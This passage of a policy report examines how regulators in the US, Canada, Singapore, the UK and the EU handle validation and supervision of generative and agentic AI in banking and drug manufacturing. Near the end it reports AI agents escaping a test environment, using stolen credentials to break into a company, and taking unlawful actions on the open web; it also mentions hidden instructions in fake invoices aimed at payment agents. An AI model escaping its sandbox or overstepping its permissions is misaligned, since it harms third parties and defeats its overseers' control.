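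These figures are minimums, because 300 cases are enough only if the validator finds no errors. With one error, the validator needs 473 cases to reach the same conclusion. A tool with a true error rate of 0.5%, well within the bank's limit, would make no errors in 300 cases only about 22% of the time. Validators would therefore often need larger samples to pass a tool that meets the limit.

#### Narrower uses

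The bank can reduce the total by allowing fewer uses, accepting fewer updates or tolerating more errors where they do little harm. Raising the limit on errors to 5%, for example, lowers the number of cases given by the shortcut from 300 to 60.

| What the bank allows | Error-free cases per year |
|---|---|
| 20 types of task, four updates, errors below 1% | 24,000 |
| Three types of task, four updates, errors below 1% | 3,600 |
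| Three types of task, one update, errors below 1% | 900 |
| Three types of task, one update, errors below 1% for loan memos and 5% for the other two | 420 |

At 15 minutes each, 420 cases take 105 hours, a reasonable amount of work for a tool that affects lending. Each reduction has a drawback, however, because employees lose some of the flexibility that made the LLM attractive, and a bank that postpones updates may miss improvements or security fixes.

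Drawing one sample of 300 from all the bank's work would save time and support a claim about the average error rate, but a task that makes up 2% of the work would contribute only about six cases. If the LLM got that task wrong a fifth of the time, there would still be about a one-in-four chance of seeing no errors in six cases.

#### Automated grading

The bank could also have a second LLM quickly compare each memo with the loan file, so that staff read only the memos it flags and a sample of the rest. If it wrongly flagged 5% of good memos, staff would have about 1,200 false alarms to check in a year instead of 24,000 memos.

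The grader will also miss some errors. If it catches only 70% of them, the bank can conclude from 300 memos without a flag only that the true error rate is below about 1.4%, and it would need about 430 such memos to lower that limit to 1%. Grading another 130 memos takes little work, but measuring the share of errors the grader catches takes much more, because at an error rate of 1% people would have to read about 10,000 memos to find 100 genuine errors to test it on. The bank could save time by inserting mistakes into good memos, but these may be easier to spot than the mistakes an LLM makes.

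More seriously, the two LLMs may make the same mistakes. If both make the same error about a certain kind of lease, the grader will approve every memo containing that error, and a larger sample will not reveal it. Using a different vendor's LLM as the grader should help, but LLM developers train their models on much of the same public text. The second vendor can also change its model without warning. The grader would probably count as a model under OSFI's broad definition, so it might need its own review.

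Doubts about automated validation predate LLM graders. Risk.net reported in *Bot's job?* that some quantitative analysts did not think AI could validate banks' models, though supervisors cautiously welcomed new methods. For loan memos, a grader is best used to find likely errors for people to examine. Its results are much weaker evidence that few errors remain, unless people regularly check the memos it approved.

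### What banks did before the exclusion

Four days before the agencies announced the exclusion, Xiao (2026) reported in Risk.net's *The do-it-all machine* on how banks were handling the problem. According to a summary in Risk.net's *Risk Management* section, only two of the 13 banks canvassed, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs, validated LLMs by default. The other 11, including Citi and JP Morgan, decided whether to validate them based on the level of risk. The summary describes banks as under pressure to manage hundreds or even thousands of new applications.

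Thirteen banks are a small sample, and Risk.net may not have chosen them to represent the industry. The survey still weakens the claim that nobody can validate these systems, since two of the largest US banks were doing something they called validation. But Risk.net's accounts do not describe the banks' tests, so "validation" could mean anything from a brief review of the vendor's documents to something close to the 300-memo test.

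The flexible approach of the other 11 is easier to defend than refusing to validate anything. Fully reviewing each of a thousand new applications would take staff away from the few that affect credit decisions. The weakness is that someone has to judge a tool's risk before anyone has tested it, and the department that wants the tool has a reason to describe it as harmless. Most banks called Copilot a productivity tool, which may have been sound for drafting emails, but the label did not stop an employee from using it to assess a borrower.

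Sharma, the model-risk leader at Citi who favours validation, set out a fuller alternative with six "pillars" in the *Journal of Operational Risk* in March 2026. According to *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, he advises treating both the underlying generative system and each application built on it as models. He also recommends giving employees a library of approved and validated prompts, which is a practical way to limit an open assistant as long as employees use it.

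Sharma and the sceptical AI head reach different conclusions, but they agree that foundation models are hard to validate in the traditional sense. Sharma told Risk.net that this is "not in dispute". He wants the bank to find and manage the particular risks of generative AI, above all hallucination, in which an LLM states something false as if it were true. A bank could follow his advice by recording the LLM's vendor, version and known weaknesses once, and then testing each important application thoroughly. The AI head's objection applies mainly to testing the LLM in general.

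Sharma ranks human review above other controls, but its value depends on how carefully the loan officer reads. An officer who checks every figure will catch most wrong numbers, but the bank will then save little time. After reading 200 accurate memos in a row, an officer may stop checking. Validators can help by telling officers which mistakes the LLM tends to make, so that they know where to look.

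Sharma writes that he based his recommendation to classify and validate these systems on real-time testing, but he did not publish the results because they were confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many errors the tests found or whether validation prevented any losses. His proposal also goes further than the practice of his employer, Citi, which Risk.net described as one of the banks that decided case by case.

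### Supervisors that kept AI inside their frameworks

Supervisors in Canada, Singapore and the United Kingdom have not excluded generative AI from their rules, which is evidence that a regulator can write principles broad enough to cover it. Their rules are weaker evidence that banks can follow those principles, because most of the relevant provisions are not yet in force.

#### Canada

OSFI will apply Guideline E-23 to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers, from 1 May 2027. The 2017 version covered only deposit-taking institutions. OSFI defines a model as something that uses assumptions or statistical techniques, including AI and machine learning, to process input data and "generate results". A loan memo is a result even though it is not a number, so the definition avoids the uncertainty in the US about whether text counts as a "quantitative estimate". OSFI declined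 firms' requests to narrow the definition.

Firms also asked what OSFI expected of generative AI compared with traditional quantitative models. Munipalle answered that OSFI had added some special considerations for AI, but that its principles "do not vary based on the algorithmic approach to modeling". The main text of the guideline refers to AI and machine learning in general and does not name AI agents. However, it treats a model's autonomy as a reason for a higher risk rating and says institutions should have processes for handling autonomous decisions. A payment agent would therefore be hard to exclude from the guideline, although OSFI offers little detail on how to test one.

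The guideline is less demanding than its scope suggests. An institution can exempt a model with negligible risk from most requirements, and OSFI does not say how often other models need review. When firms asked whether they could treat ChatGPT more lightly for summarising documents or writing marketing emails, OSFI left the risk rating to them. A Canadian bank could therefore treat Copilot much as most American banks did. But OSFI expects a "robust process" to approve and track such exemptions, so the bank would have a record of who rated Copilot's risk as negligible. It would also have to reconsider that rating if employees began using Copilot for credit decisions.

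The guideline is not yet in force, so no one yet knows how well this works. OSFI noted that many institutions had already begun the necessary changes. Firms had asked for three years to prepare instead of the one year OSFI proposed, which suggests that they expected considerable work, though the request concerned the whole guideline, not only AI.

#### Singapore

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, issued AI-specific guidelines on 7 October 2026. They cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and AI agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that institutions are accountable for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide. A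 bank would therefore be accountable for a bad loan memo produced by a vendor's AI.

The MAS guidelines' expectations on oversight and risk-management systems apply from 7 October 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle apply from 7 October 2028. The November 2025 draft would have given institutions 12 months to prepare, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore*. MAS gave them twice as long for the life-cycle controls, which are the closest to validation and will not take effect for nearly two years.

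*MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS plans to consult the industry again in 2027 about what further guidance on agents would be useful. Unlike the American agencies, MAS put agents under its general principles first and left the details for later. This suggests that uncertainty about the details need not delay broad principles. However, MAS also wrote separate guidelines for AI, which gives some support to the view that the technology needs its own rules.

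Singapore has more published evidence of practice than Canada. MAS reviewed selected banks and described what they did well in an information paper, *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024). The paper includes generative AI in model risk management and covers validation, deployment and monitoring. The tests it describes included checks of how outputs respond to changed inputs, how results vary across groups of people, and how well systems resist deliberate attacks, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted MAS artificial intelligence model risk management observations for financial institutions*. In March 2026 MAS added a toolkit that covers generative and agentic AI, written with 24 banks, insurers and other companies, according to the announcement reproduced in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026).

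The review is evidence that some banks were already applying familiar model-risk methods to AI. But MAS chose the banks and set out to collect good practices, so the review is a poor guide to how often validation failed or how much it cost.

#### The United Kingdom

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, published its model-risk principles, *SS1/23*, in May 2023. They apply to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. In *PS6/23*, the PRA explained that it had considered a wider scope but had not yet finished defining a simpler regime for smaller firms. It reminded those firms that they must still manage the risks of their models.

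The Bank of England told the government in an April 2026 letter that the principles do not depend on the type of technology, but that the PRA deliberately included factors relevant to AI, according to Financial Institutions News. The PRA has since updated *SS1/23*, according to its online Rulebook entry. From 16 April 2026, the day before the American exclusion, the PRA expected firms with their own capital models to assess their stress-test models against the principles too, under *LIAF01/26* (2026).

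The PRA (2025) reported that it held two meetings with 21 firms in October 2025 about applying the principles to AI and machine learning. It planned more for 2026, according to the law firm TLT's *The Bank of England and PRA set out plans for safe AI*. The Bank of England and another regulator have also set up a group of public and private organisations, which is working on the explainability of generative AI and on dependence on a few outside vendors, and has discussed AI agents, according to *Letter from Sarah Breeden and Sam Woods to Chancellor*. These topics match the hardest parts of validating the loan-memo tool. The British approach lets supervisors work on them while the general principles stay in place, but meetings and plans are weak evidence of how well banks have validated any particular LLM.

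### Which parts of the misfit argument hold

The argument is right about conceptual soundness. Validators cannot inspect a vendor's LLM as they inspect a credit model, and testing its results doesn't fully make up for that. The argument is also right that nobody can validate an open-ended assistant for every possible use. A bank that gives employees an unrestricted chat window has to rely mostly on other controls, such as staff training, access limits and records of use.

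Agents make both problems worse. If an agent takes 20 steps to complete a task and has an independent 1% chance of error at each step, about 18% of its tasks will contain at least one error. A bank that tested the steps separately would therefore underestimate how often tasks go wrong, and the agent may choose different steps each time. Validators would have to test whole tasks, preferably in a copy of the bank's systems where the agent cannot move real money.

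The lack of a single right answer is a weaker objection. It rules out the simplest kind of backtest, but a validator can still check whether a memo contains the right figures and mentions the lawsuit. Vendor updates mainly add to the cost, which the bank can limit by narrowing the tool's uses or retesting the riskiest ones first. The argument gives almost no reason to drop the inventory, the named owner or independent challenge, because none of these depends on what the vendor reveals about the training data.

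The argument against applying model-risk rules to generative AI is weakest for an LLM that estimates a borrower's probability of default, because the bank can compare the estimates with actual defaults, as it would for a conventional credit model.

Cost was a stronger objection to the 2011 guidance than to its 2026 replacement. The 2011 guidance called for yearly reviews, so a manager with a thousand LLM applications had reason to worry. The agencies could have kept generative AI under the looser 2026 principles and let each bank decide whether a tool needed 24,000 test cases, 420 or none.

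## Who has supervised bank AI in the United States since the exclusion

Bank examiners continued to ask about generative AI after the exclusion of April 2026. Examiners, the agency staff who inspect a bank's records, systems and controls, may question any practice that could endanger the bank. But after April they had no federal document on model risk that covered chatbots and agents. State regulators and the OCC have since written documents that fill part of the gap.

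### Examiners' questions in spring and summer

New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, acted first. In May it sent the industry letters about the cybersecurity risks of frontier AI. According to Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance on Frontier AI*, the department was concerned about models that could make finding and exploiting software flaws much faster and more effective. It told firms to check whether their security programmes were still adequate. The letters created no new rules, but a state regulation already requires these programmes, so a firm that keeps an outdated one could be breaking the law.

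These letters deal mainly with attackers' use of AI, so a bank could do everything New York asked and still use an LLM that leaves debts out of loan memos.

By June, the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking banks during routine examinations to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, customer identity checks and sanctions screening, according to a Reuters report in The Daily Record, *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026). One of the report's three anonymous sources said AI came up in every examination.

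Examiners asked whether a tool could reach or infer data it had no permission to use. An LLM that searches a bank's files might, for example, work out from several harmless documents that a customer is about to sell a company. Examiners also asked whether the bank had a "kill switch" to shut a system down, who had authority to use it, and whether the bank could leave a vendor after a security failure.

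Two months after the exclusion, Reuters's sources listed model risk management among the existing frameworks that the agencies were applying to AI. This is surprising. The sources may have meant older machine learning, which is still in scope, or examiners may have kept applying familiar ideas to generative tools as well. Either way, a bank could not have learned from the April guidance what an examiner would ask about an LLM.

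The sources said the agencies were gathering information and had not restricted particular uses. They also said AI was advancing much faster than regulators could study it and write rules, so formal guidance might soon be out of date. This supports the weaker reading of "novel and rapidly evolving", in which the agencies worried that detailed advice would become outdated but did not think testing was impossible.

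Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, left room for a change of policy. She said in May that banks were relying on existing risk-management frameworks for AI and that "we should assess whether our supervisory guidance is fit for the future", The Daily Record reported. In July she argued for lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI and said she was working with regulators abroad to emphasise innovation, according to Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*. Lighter regulation of low-risk uses requires a way to distinguish them from high-risk ones, but the exclusion she had defended in April does not make that distinction.

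US agencies also helped the Financial Stability Board, an international body where financial authorities coordinate policy, prepare a draft of 12 sound practices on AI. The board's recommendations do not bind banks or national regulators, so even a final version would give US examiners no new power, though it could influence what they regard as normal practice.

### The missing request for information

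In April the three bank agencies promised to ask the public "in the near future" about banks' use of generative and agentic AI. On 12 June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) quoted that promise, and Reuters still described the request only as planned. It is unclear whether the agencies ever issued it. Two reports on the OCC's November framework, Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026) and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), do not mention it.

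The examiners' questions partly substituted for a public request, and in one respect they worked better, because a bank can ignore a public request but must answer its examiner. However, banks and agencies keep the contents of examinations confidential. Consumer groups, researchers and AI vendors could have answered a public request and read the banks' replies, but they have no comparable way to correct what examiners hear in private. Small banks also cannot learn from the answers how larger banks test their tools.

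### What the states did in September

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks by number, according to Pape (2026) in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. Most of the largest banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America, have national charters, so the OCC supervises them.

On 16 September the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the umbrella group for state agencies, published a framework for examining AI. It contains questions that examiners may ask, documents they may request and tiers for sorting uses by risk. PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) points out that the framework covers the generative systems that federal model-risk guidance leaves out. Examiners do not have to use it, so practice may differ between states. But banks can read the questions in advance, which gives them some of the guidance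 they lost in April.

The conference wrote the states' framework for both state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial institutions, according to the news release carried by Targeted News Service. Many mortgage lenders and money-transfer companies have such licences. The Consumer Bankers Association complained in 2025 that lenders without a bank charter faced less scrutiny of their models than banks. If states use the framework, that difference should shrink for AI.

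Almost every state-chartered bank also has a federal supervisor, either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. A state examiner could therefore bring such a bank a list of questions about its chatbot, and a few months later a federal examiner could review the same bank under model-risk guidance that leaves chatbots out. The two examiners might still reach the same conclusions, since both can rely on general standards of safe banking.

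#### The attorneys general's letter

A week after the state framework appeared, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to regulate AI developers immediately. They warned that unchecked development could threaten the financial system, critical infrastructure and national security, according to Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026). They made five demands:

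- federal oversight of safety testing, led by experts and using consistent benchmarks
- a government-led response to incidents, with public findings
- experienced leaders who can make critical safety decisions without pressure to maximise profit
- international cooperation to pace AI progress and prevent harmful superintelligence
- no override of state laws, and full authority for state officials to enforce federal protections

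The attorneys general were asking for supervision of the companies that build AI, over which bank examiners have little authority. Their demands would not restore model-risk guidance for banks that use generative AI. A federal safety test might show that a model tends to break into other computers to complete a task, but it would be unlikely to show that the same model misreads a restaurant's accounts.

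The last demand also puts them in conflict with the American Bankers Association, which had asked the White House for a federal framework that overrides state requirements. Banks that operate in many states would find a single set of rules easier to follow. But after the federal exclusion, the state framework was one of the few published documents on examining a bank's generative AI, and a broad override might have weakened it.

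#### Harker's case for existing tools

On 25 September Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners did not need to wait for new rules. He noted that recent federal guidance had not set rules for AI, but thought examiners already had some tools to make sure these systems operate safely.

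His view fits what examiners were already doing in June. It also weakens the case for the exclusion, because if existing tools work for AI, the agencies could have told banks so in April. But without a published explanation of how those tools apply to AI, one examiner might accept a vendor's test results for an LLM while another asks the bank to test the model again.

### The questions in October

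In October, regulators asked more about security and loss of control. Three US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed technology, whether they used AI agents in cyber defence and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from an attack or failure.

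In the same month Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called for lifting limits on examiners. The OCC and FDIC rule of August 2026, which restricts formal criticism to legal violations and practices that threaten serious harm, shows how such limits could affect the supervision of AI. If an examiner found that nobody at a bank could shut down an agent that makes large payments, the potential loss might be serious enough for formal criticism. If the agent only drafted loan memos, the examiner could probably only make an observation. Asking banks better questions about AI is of limited use if they can disregard such observations.

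### The OCC's framework of November 2026

On 4 November the OCC published *Super Intelligence*, its framework for examining banks' use of AI. The OCC described it as the first guidance of its kind, Reuters reported (Schroeder). That is true only in a narrow sense, because the states had published their guidance seven weeks earlier and the OCC had already told examiners in a 2021 booklet that AI might fall within model-risk guidance.

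The OCC states in a footnote that the April guidance still covers AI that is neither generative nor agentic, which makes the new framework "more applicable to generative and agentic" systems. The OCC wrote the framework, which is largely about these systems, seven months after excluding them from the April guidance. It used AI to help prepare the framework and says a human reviewed, edited and approved the content.

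#### Six pillars and sixteen components

The OCC divides the subject into sixteen components and groups these under six "pillars". Human controls and cybersecurity each appear under two pillars.

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What follows if its output or action is unfit | Risk classification and criticality |
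| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human controls, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | Governance, human controls, performance monitoring, reporting |
| Resilience | How the bank detects failures and recovers | Operational resilience, cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls work | Testing, documentation, vendor risk, internal audit and independent challenge |

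According to Morrison Foerster, under the first component a bank may write down what an agent is for, who can start it, which data and systems it can use, and when a person must review or suspend it. For example, a bank that wants an agent to pay its suppliers' invoices might let it pay approved suppliers up to $10,000 but not add a supplier or change an account number.

These limits also help with security. According to Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC's position, a bank may treat an agent's permissions and tools as part of its "attack surface", the points where an attacker could get in. A criminal who hides instructions in a fake invoice can do less damage if the agent cannot change account numbers.

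The OCC distinguishes between a human "in the loop", who approves each output or action before it takes effect, and a human "on the loop", who watches the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. If the agent makes 100,000 payments a month and each takes a person one minute to approve, approval would take about 1,670 hours a month, the work of roughly ten full-time employees. The bank would probably choose to monitor the agent instead. But if payments leave the bank within seconds, the person watching may see a mistake only after the money has gone. A short delay on unusual payments would give that person a better chance to intervene in time.

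The OCC also suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Ordinary testing can easily miss these rare events. If the agent pays the wrong account once in 10,000 payments, it will make about ten such mistakes a month, but a test of 300 payments would have only about a 3% chance of including one. The bank would need another way to find them, such as automatically checking every payment against the supplier's records.

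Another component deals with AI that the bank does not run. A bank may plan for outside agents that use its usual channels, such as a customer's assistant logging in to move money. Rules that cover only a bank's own models would not address this risk.

#### Risk tiers

The OCC proposes sorting uses of AI into tiers by the consequences of failure, the decisions left to the system and the degree of human oversight, "rather than the technical sophistication" of the AI. It calls both the method and the tier definitions illustrative, so banks may use others. An assessment might consider whether a mistake can be reversed, how sensitive the data is, how much a customer could lose and how many other systems depend on the result.

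A strong LLM that edits internal emails would probably be in a low tier, because an employee can correct a bad sentence before sending it. The loan-memo tool belongs higher, since its mistakes can influence credit decisions, although the loan officer makes the final choice. The payment agent might belong higher still.

This method is hard to reconcile with the scope clause in the OCC's April guidance, which covers a statistical model for small credit limits but not an LLM that estimates default on large business loans. In November, the OCC also described its approach as "technology-neutral", according to Newsroom America, although the guidance excludes two technologies by name.

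#### The return of model-risk principles

One of the sixteen components is called "Model Risk Management Extensions". Morrison Foerster explains that examiners may find some model-risk principles useful for the development, validation, use and monitoring of these systems. How often a bank tests a system and how independent the testers are may depend on the possible consequences, how quickly the system changes, whether its answers vary and how much the bank relies on a vendor.

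Supporters of the exclusion thought model-risk rules did not fit generative AI, and their main reasons included its variable answers, frequent changes and dependence on vendors. In November the OCC treated these features as reasons to adapt the rules. It did not say how many cases a validator should check or how much to trust a vendor's tests, so its position is closer to Harker's than to a full programme for validating LLMs. But the OCC no longer seems to see these features, if it ever did, as a reason to set aside all the principles.

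#### No expectations for banks

The OCC wrote the framework for its examiners and states that it sets no supervisory expectations for banks. Newsroom America reports that banks do not have to use it to assess their own AI. The OCC often uses tentative wording, saying for instance that a bank "may" keep an inventory and that controls "could" increase with the consequences of failure.

Reuters noted that banks typically comply closely with guidance of this kind even though it is not legally binding. This seems likely, since a bank that knows what its examiner may ask has good reason to prepare an answer. The OCC may therefore have created some informal expectations, even though it denied doing so. The 2011 guidance on model risk had a similar effect, and the industry complained about it for years.

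The OCC's treatment of risk appetite, the amount of risk a bank's board is willing to accept, shows how this could happen. The OCC says that banks don't need to define a separate risk appetite for AI. But according to Morrison Foerster, it also says in its governance component that the board and senior management "may establish" one. A cautious bank might write a separate statement in case an examiner asks for it, particularly if its competitors have done so.

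The disclaimer matters more when a bank and an examiner disagree. An examiner can use the framework to find out that a bank tested its loan-memo tool on only 20 files, but cannot criticise the bank for not following it. Under the August rule, the weak testing would rarely justify formal criticism either.

#### Novelty in April and in November

In April the OCC and the other agencies called generative and agentic AI "novel and rapidly evolving" and left them out. In November the OCC described them in nearly the same way, as "novel technologies which are experiencing rapid evolution", but said it would respond by updating the framework regularly, as a "living document".

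Both decisions may be defensible. Changing guidance for banks may require thousands of institutions to revise their policies, while changing an examiner's guide mainly affects the agency's own staff. The OCC could also update its framework alone, whereas three agencies had to agree on the April text. And by November the OCC had spent months asking banks about AI, so it presumably knew more than in the spring.

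But the April principles were broad and unenforceable, so they should also have been easy to revise. The agencies could have applied them to generative AI with the same warning that the advice would change. The November framework shows that a regulator can publish advice during rapid change if it is willing to update it. The exclusion may still have been useful if the OCC needed those months to learn.

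### Which examiners still lack a guide

The OCC's framework applies only to its own examiners. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC joined the OCC in the exclusion but not in publishing the replacement. This can matter even within one company, because the OCC examines a national bank while the Federal Reserve supervises its parent company. If the whole group uses one LLM, the two agencies may ask about it using different criteria.

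Federal and state supervisors usually avoid this with a common text from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, through which they coordinate their examinations. Cain writes in *Preparing for AI Governance Examinations* that the council had not issued a booklet on AI, and advises institutions to expect questions about AI anyway, under existing standards. The advice is sensible, but a bank must still guess how an examiner will adapt standards written for other technology.

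Some banks also have AI that they did not knowingly choose. Cain notes that vendors build it into fraud monitoring, cybersecurity and customer-service products, often with little visible change. A bank could acquire a generative tool through a routine software update without anyone classifying its risk. The OCC's tiers and the states' tiers don't help much until someone notices the tool. Asking banks to map their AI may therefore be useful even before examiners judge any tests.

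### AI developers that supply banks

Much of the generative AI in American banks comes from outside companies, which bank agencies supervise mainly through the banks that buy from them. In June, according to The Daily Record, examiners were asking how banks made sure that vendors and their subcontractors met the same governance and security standards as the banks.

This works best when the bank can insist on answers or switch suppliers. A large bank might persuade a developer to give notice before changing a model, but a small bank that buys lending software may have no contract with the developer. If the developer won't explain a change, the small bank can complain to the software company or stop using the product, but it cannot make the developer reply. Even an exit plan may not help if the new supplier relies on the same LLM.

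Federal agencies also have some direct power over companies that serve banks. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets a bank's regulator examine certain services that another company performs for the bank, as if the bank were performing them on its own premises. These services include bookkeeping, accounting, statistical and similar functions. Using an LLM to take figures from a borrower's accounts might well qualify, especially if the developer runs the model on its own computers for the bank.

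The law is less useful for examining the model itself. It covers services performed for a bank, so an examiner might look at how a developer protects the bank's data or announces updates. That power probably would not extend to how the developer trained a general-purpose model before any bank bought access to it, or to what the model does for customers in other industries. GAO noted in its 2025 report on AI in finance that the National Credit Union Administration lacks even this power over credit unions' technology suppliers.

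Supervising AI through individual banks can also miss a problem the banks share. If 500 banks use products built on one LLM, and an update makes that LLM miss a certain type of debt, each bank may see a few odd memos and treat them as isolated mistakes. An agency that compared reports from all 500 could recognise the pattern. The OCC mentions concentrations among the things a bank may report internally, but a single bank knows only its own suppliers. To find the shared dependence, the agencies would have to collect and compare the banks' inventories, or examine the developer.

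The safety testing and incident investigations that the attorneys general want would cover some of what bank law does not. Until Congress acts on such proposals, a bank examiner who doubts a developer's methods will usually have to raise the matter with the bank.

### Documented harm and feared harm

The most alarming predictions concern the whole financial system. Some people who spoke to Anand and colleagues feared that cyberattacks or rogue agents could undermine global financial stability, and an executive at a large European bank worried about major damage within six months. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor and Bowman's predecessor as vice chair for supervision, had warned in February 2025 that AI agents at different firms might adopt similar trading strategies and worsen market swings. These are forecasts by informed people, some of them anonymous, not reports of losses.

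In October, according to Anand and colleagues, the security company CrowdStrike said that a person in China had probably used a Chinese-developed AI agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks. According to the Illinois Attorney General, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic and Meta later acknowledged that their agents had reached the open web and taken dangerous and unlawful actions.

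These cases are good evidence that AI can help attackers and that developers sometimes lose control of agents. But none involved an American bank whose own generative AI had produced a bad estimate or a faulty memo, so they are weak evidence about the exclusion. A bank that had validated every LLM it used would still have faced the kind of attack CrowdStrike described. Stronger passwords, faster software fixes and tested recovery plans would have been more relevant, and the April exclusion left the separate rules on those in place.

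The exclusion is more likely to cause smaller failures, such as a chatbot that gives customers wrong information about fees or a memo that leads a bank to refuse a sound business. These rarely make the news because the customer may never learn that AI was involved, the bank has little reason to announce it, and anything an examiner finds remains confidential. The lack of reported cases since April is therefore weak evidence of how often these mistakes occur.

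## The draft EU exclusion of generative AI from critical drug manufacturing

In July 2025, European regulators published the draft Annex 22 on AI in drug factories. It is stricter than the American bank exclusion because it would also ban manufacturers from using generative AI for critical work. The regulators are now reconsidering that ban.

### How the draft annex came about

Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is the set of quality rules for making medicines. Many tests destroy the tablet or vial, so a manufacturer cannot check every dose it sells. GMP therefore governs the whole process. A manufacturer must write down how it makes each product, train its staff, show that its equipment works and investigate any deviation from the written procedure.

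The EU's GMP guide has general chapters and numbered annexes on particular subjects. Annex 11 covers computerised systems, such as the software that controls a tablet press or stores laboratory results. Manufacturers must validate these systems, control changes to them and protect their records. The annex in force dates from 2011 and does not mention AI.

A working group of inspectors that meets at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) decided to write a separate annex on AI while revising Annex 11 in 2025, according to EMA's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2026). The group drafted the new annex, Annex 22, with PIC/S, an association of medicines inspectorates from 57 authorities. Ib Alstrup of the Danish Medicines Agency chaired the drafting of both annexes, according to ECA's *Data Integrity & IT Compliance Group Developments September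 through December 2025*.

Readers disagree about how binding an annex is. *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026), by IFPMA, the international trade association of research-based drug companies, describes the EU annexes as regulation and not just guidance. IntuitionLabs (2026) says that the binding duties are in EU legislation and that the guide helps interpret them. IntuitionLabs is closer to the legal position, but inspectors use the guide to judge factories, and a manufacturer that fails an inspection can lose its permission to supply the EU. The word "should" therefore carries more weight in an annex than in American bank guidance.

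### The scope clause

Annex 22 would apply to AI in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It would cover only models that learned their function from data, do not keep learning during use (static), and always give the same output for the same input (deterministic).

Under the draft, models should not be used in critical applications unless they are static and give repeatable output. The draft presents the ban on generative AI and LLMs as a consequence of this rule, in a sentence that begins "Following the above". Most LLMs are static in the draft's sense, because developers fix their parameters before release and conversations do not change them. They fail the rule because their output varies. But the draft also excludes LLMs by name, so a manufacturer probably could not bring one into scope by making its output repeatable.

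An American bank may still use an LLM to estimate loan defaults, but a drug manufacturer that followed the draft annex could not let one decide whether to reject a batch. The main drawback of the European approach is therefore that, if an LLM would do some critical job better than people do, manufacturers and patients lose that benefit.

Manufacturers could still use generative AI in non-critical work. Qualified staff would be responsible for checking that its outputs suit their purpose, and the manufacturer "may" consider the annex's other principles. These uses would get the least supervision, and much would depend on which uses each manufacturer treated as non-critical. Suppose an LLM summarises deviations, and an employee uses the summaries to decide which to investigate first. The manufacturer could call this use non-critical. But if a summary understates a contamination problem and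 the investigation starts a week late, it would be hard to argue that the LLM had no direct impact on patients.

*Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) points out that the draft never mentions AI agents. A manufacturer would therefore have to work out from an agent's components whether the ban applies to it. An agent built on an LLM is generative, so the ban would apply.

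### Four controls, applied to a classifier and an LLM

Drapeau argues that a manufacturer would struggle to make an LLM comply with the annex even without the scope clause, because four of the controls depend on properties that an LLM may lack.

Suppose a manufacturer photographs every tablet on a production line, and an image classifier accepts or rejects each one. The classifier is static and deterministic, so Annex 22 would cover it. Manufacturers have already used similar software to inspect filled injectable drugs, and IFPMA says it can reject fewer good units than older software does. The tablet manufacturer also wants to use an LLM, hosted by a vendor, to read deviation reports and rate each deviation as low, medium or high risk.

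#### Independent test data

The factory must test the classifier on tablets that its developers did not use to build it. If the developers photographed one chipped tablet 20 times and split the pictures between the training and test data, the classifier could pass by recognising that tablet and still miss a chip on a different one.

PIC/S and the EMA's inspectors therefore want developers to separate the test data before training starts, keep it away from the people who train the model and log every access. This also applies to physical objects, so a tablet used in training should not normally be used again in the final test. The draft also discourages artificial test data, so a factory that tested its model on AI-generated pictures of chipped tablets would need to justify this fully.

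The vendor trained the LLM on a vast collection of text that the factory cannot inspect. Drapeau concludes that nobody can prove the test data is independent of the training data, because that collection might have included the test reports or very similar documents.

The drafters also accept test data that a manufacturer collects after training is complete. If the vendor finished a version of the LLM in March, reports that the factory's staff write in April cannot have been part of its training. Some will resemble older reports, but that does not make the test unfair, because some of the reports that the LLM has to rate later will too.

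Repeating the test is harder because once the factory has sent its April reports to the vendor's computers, the vendor could use them to train the next version unless the contract forbids it. A cautious manufacturer would collect new cases for each version.

#### Feature attribution

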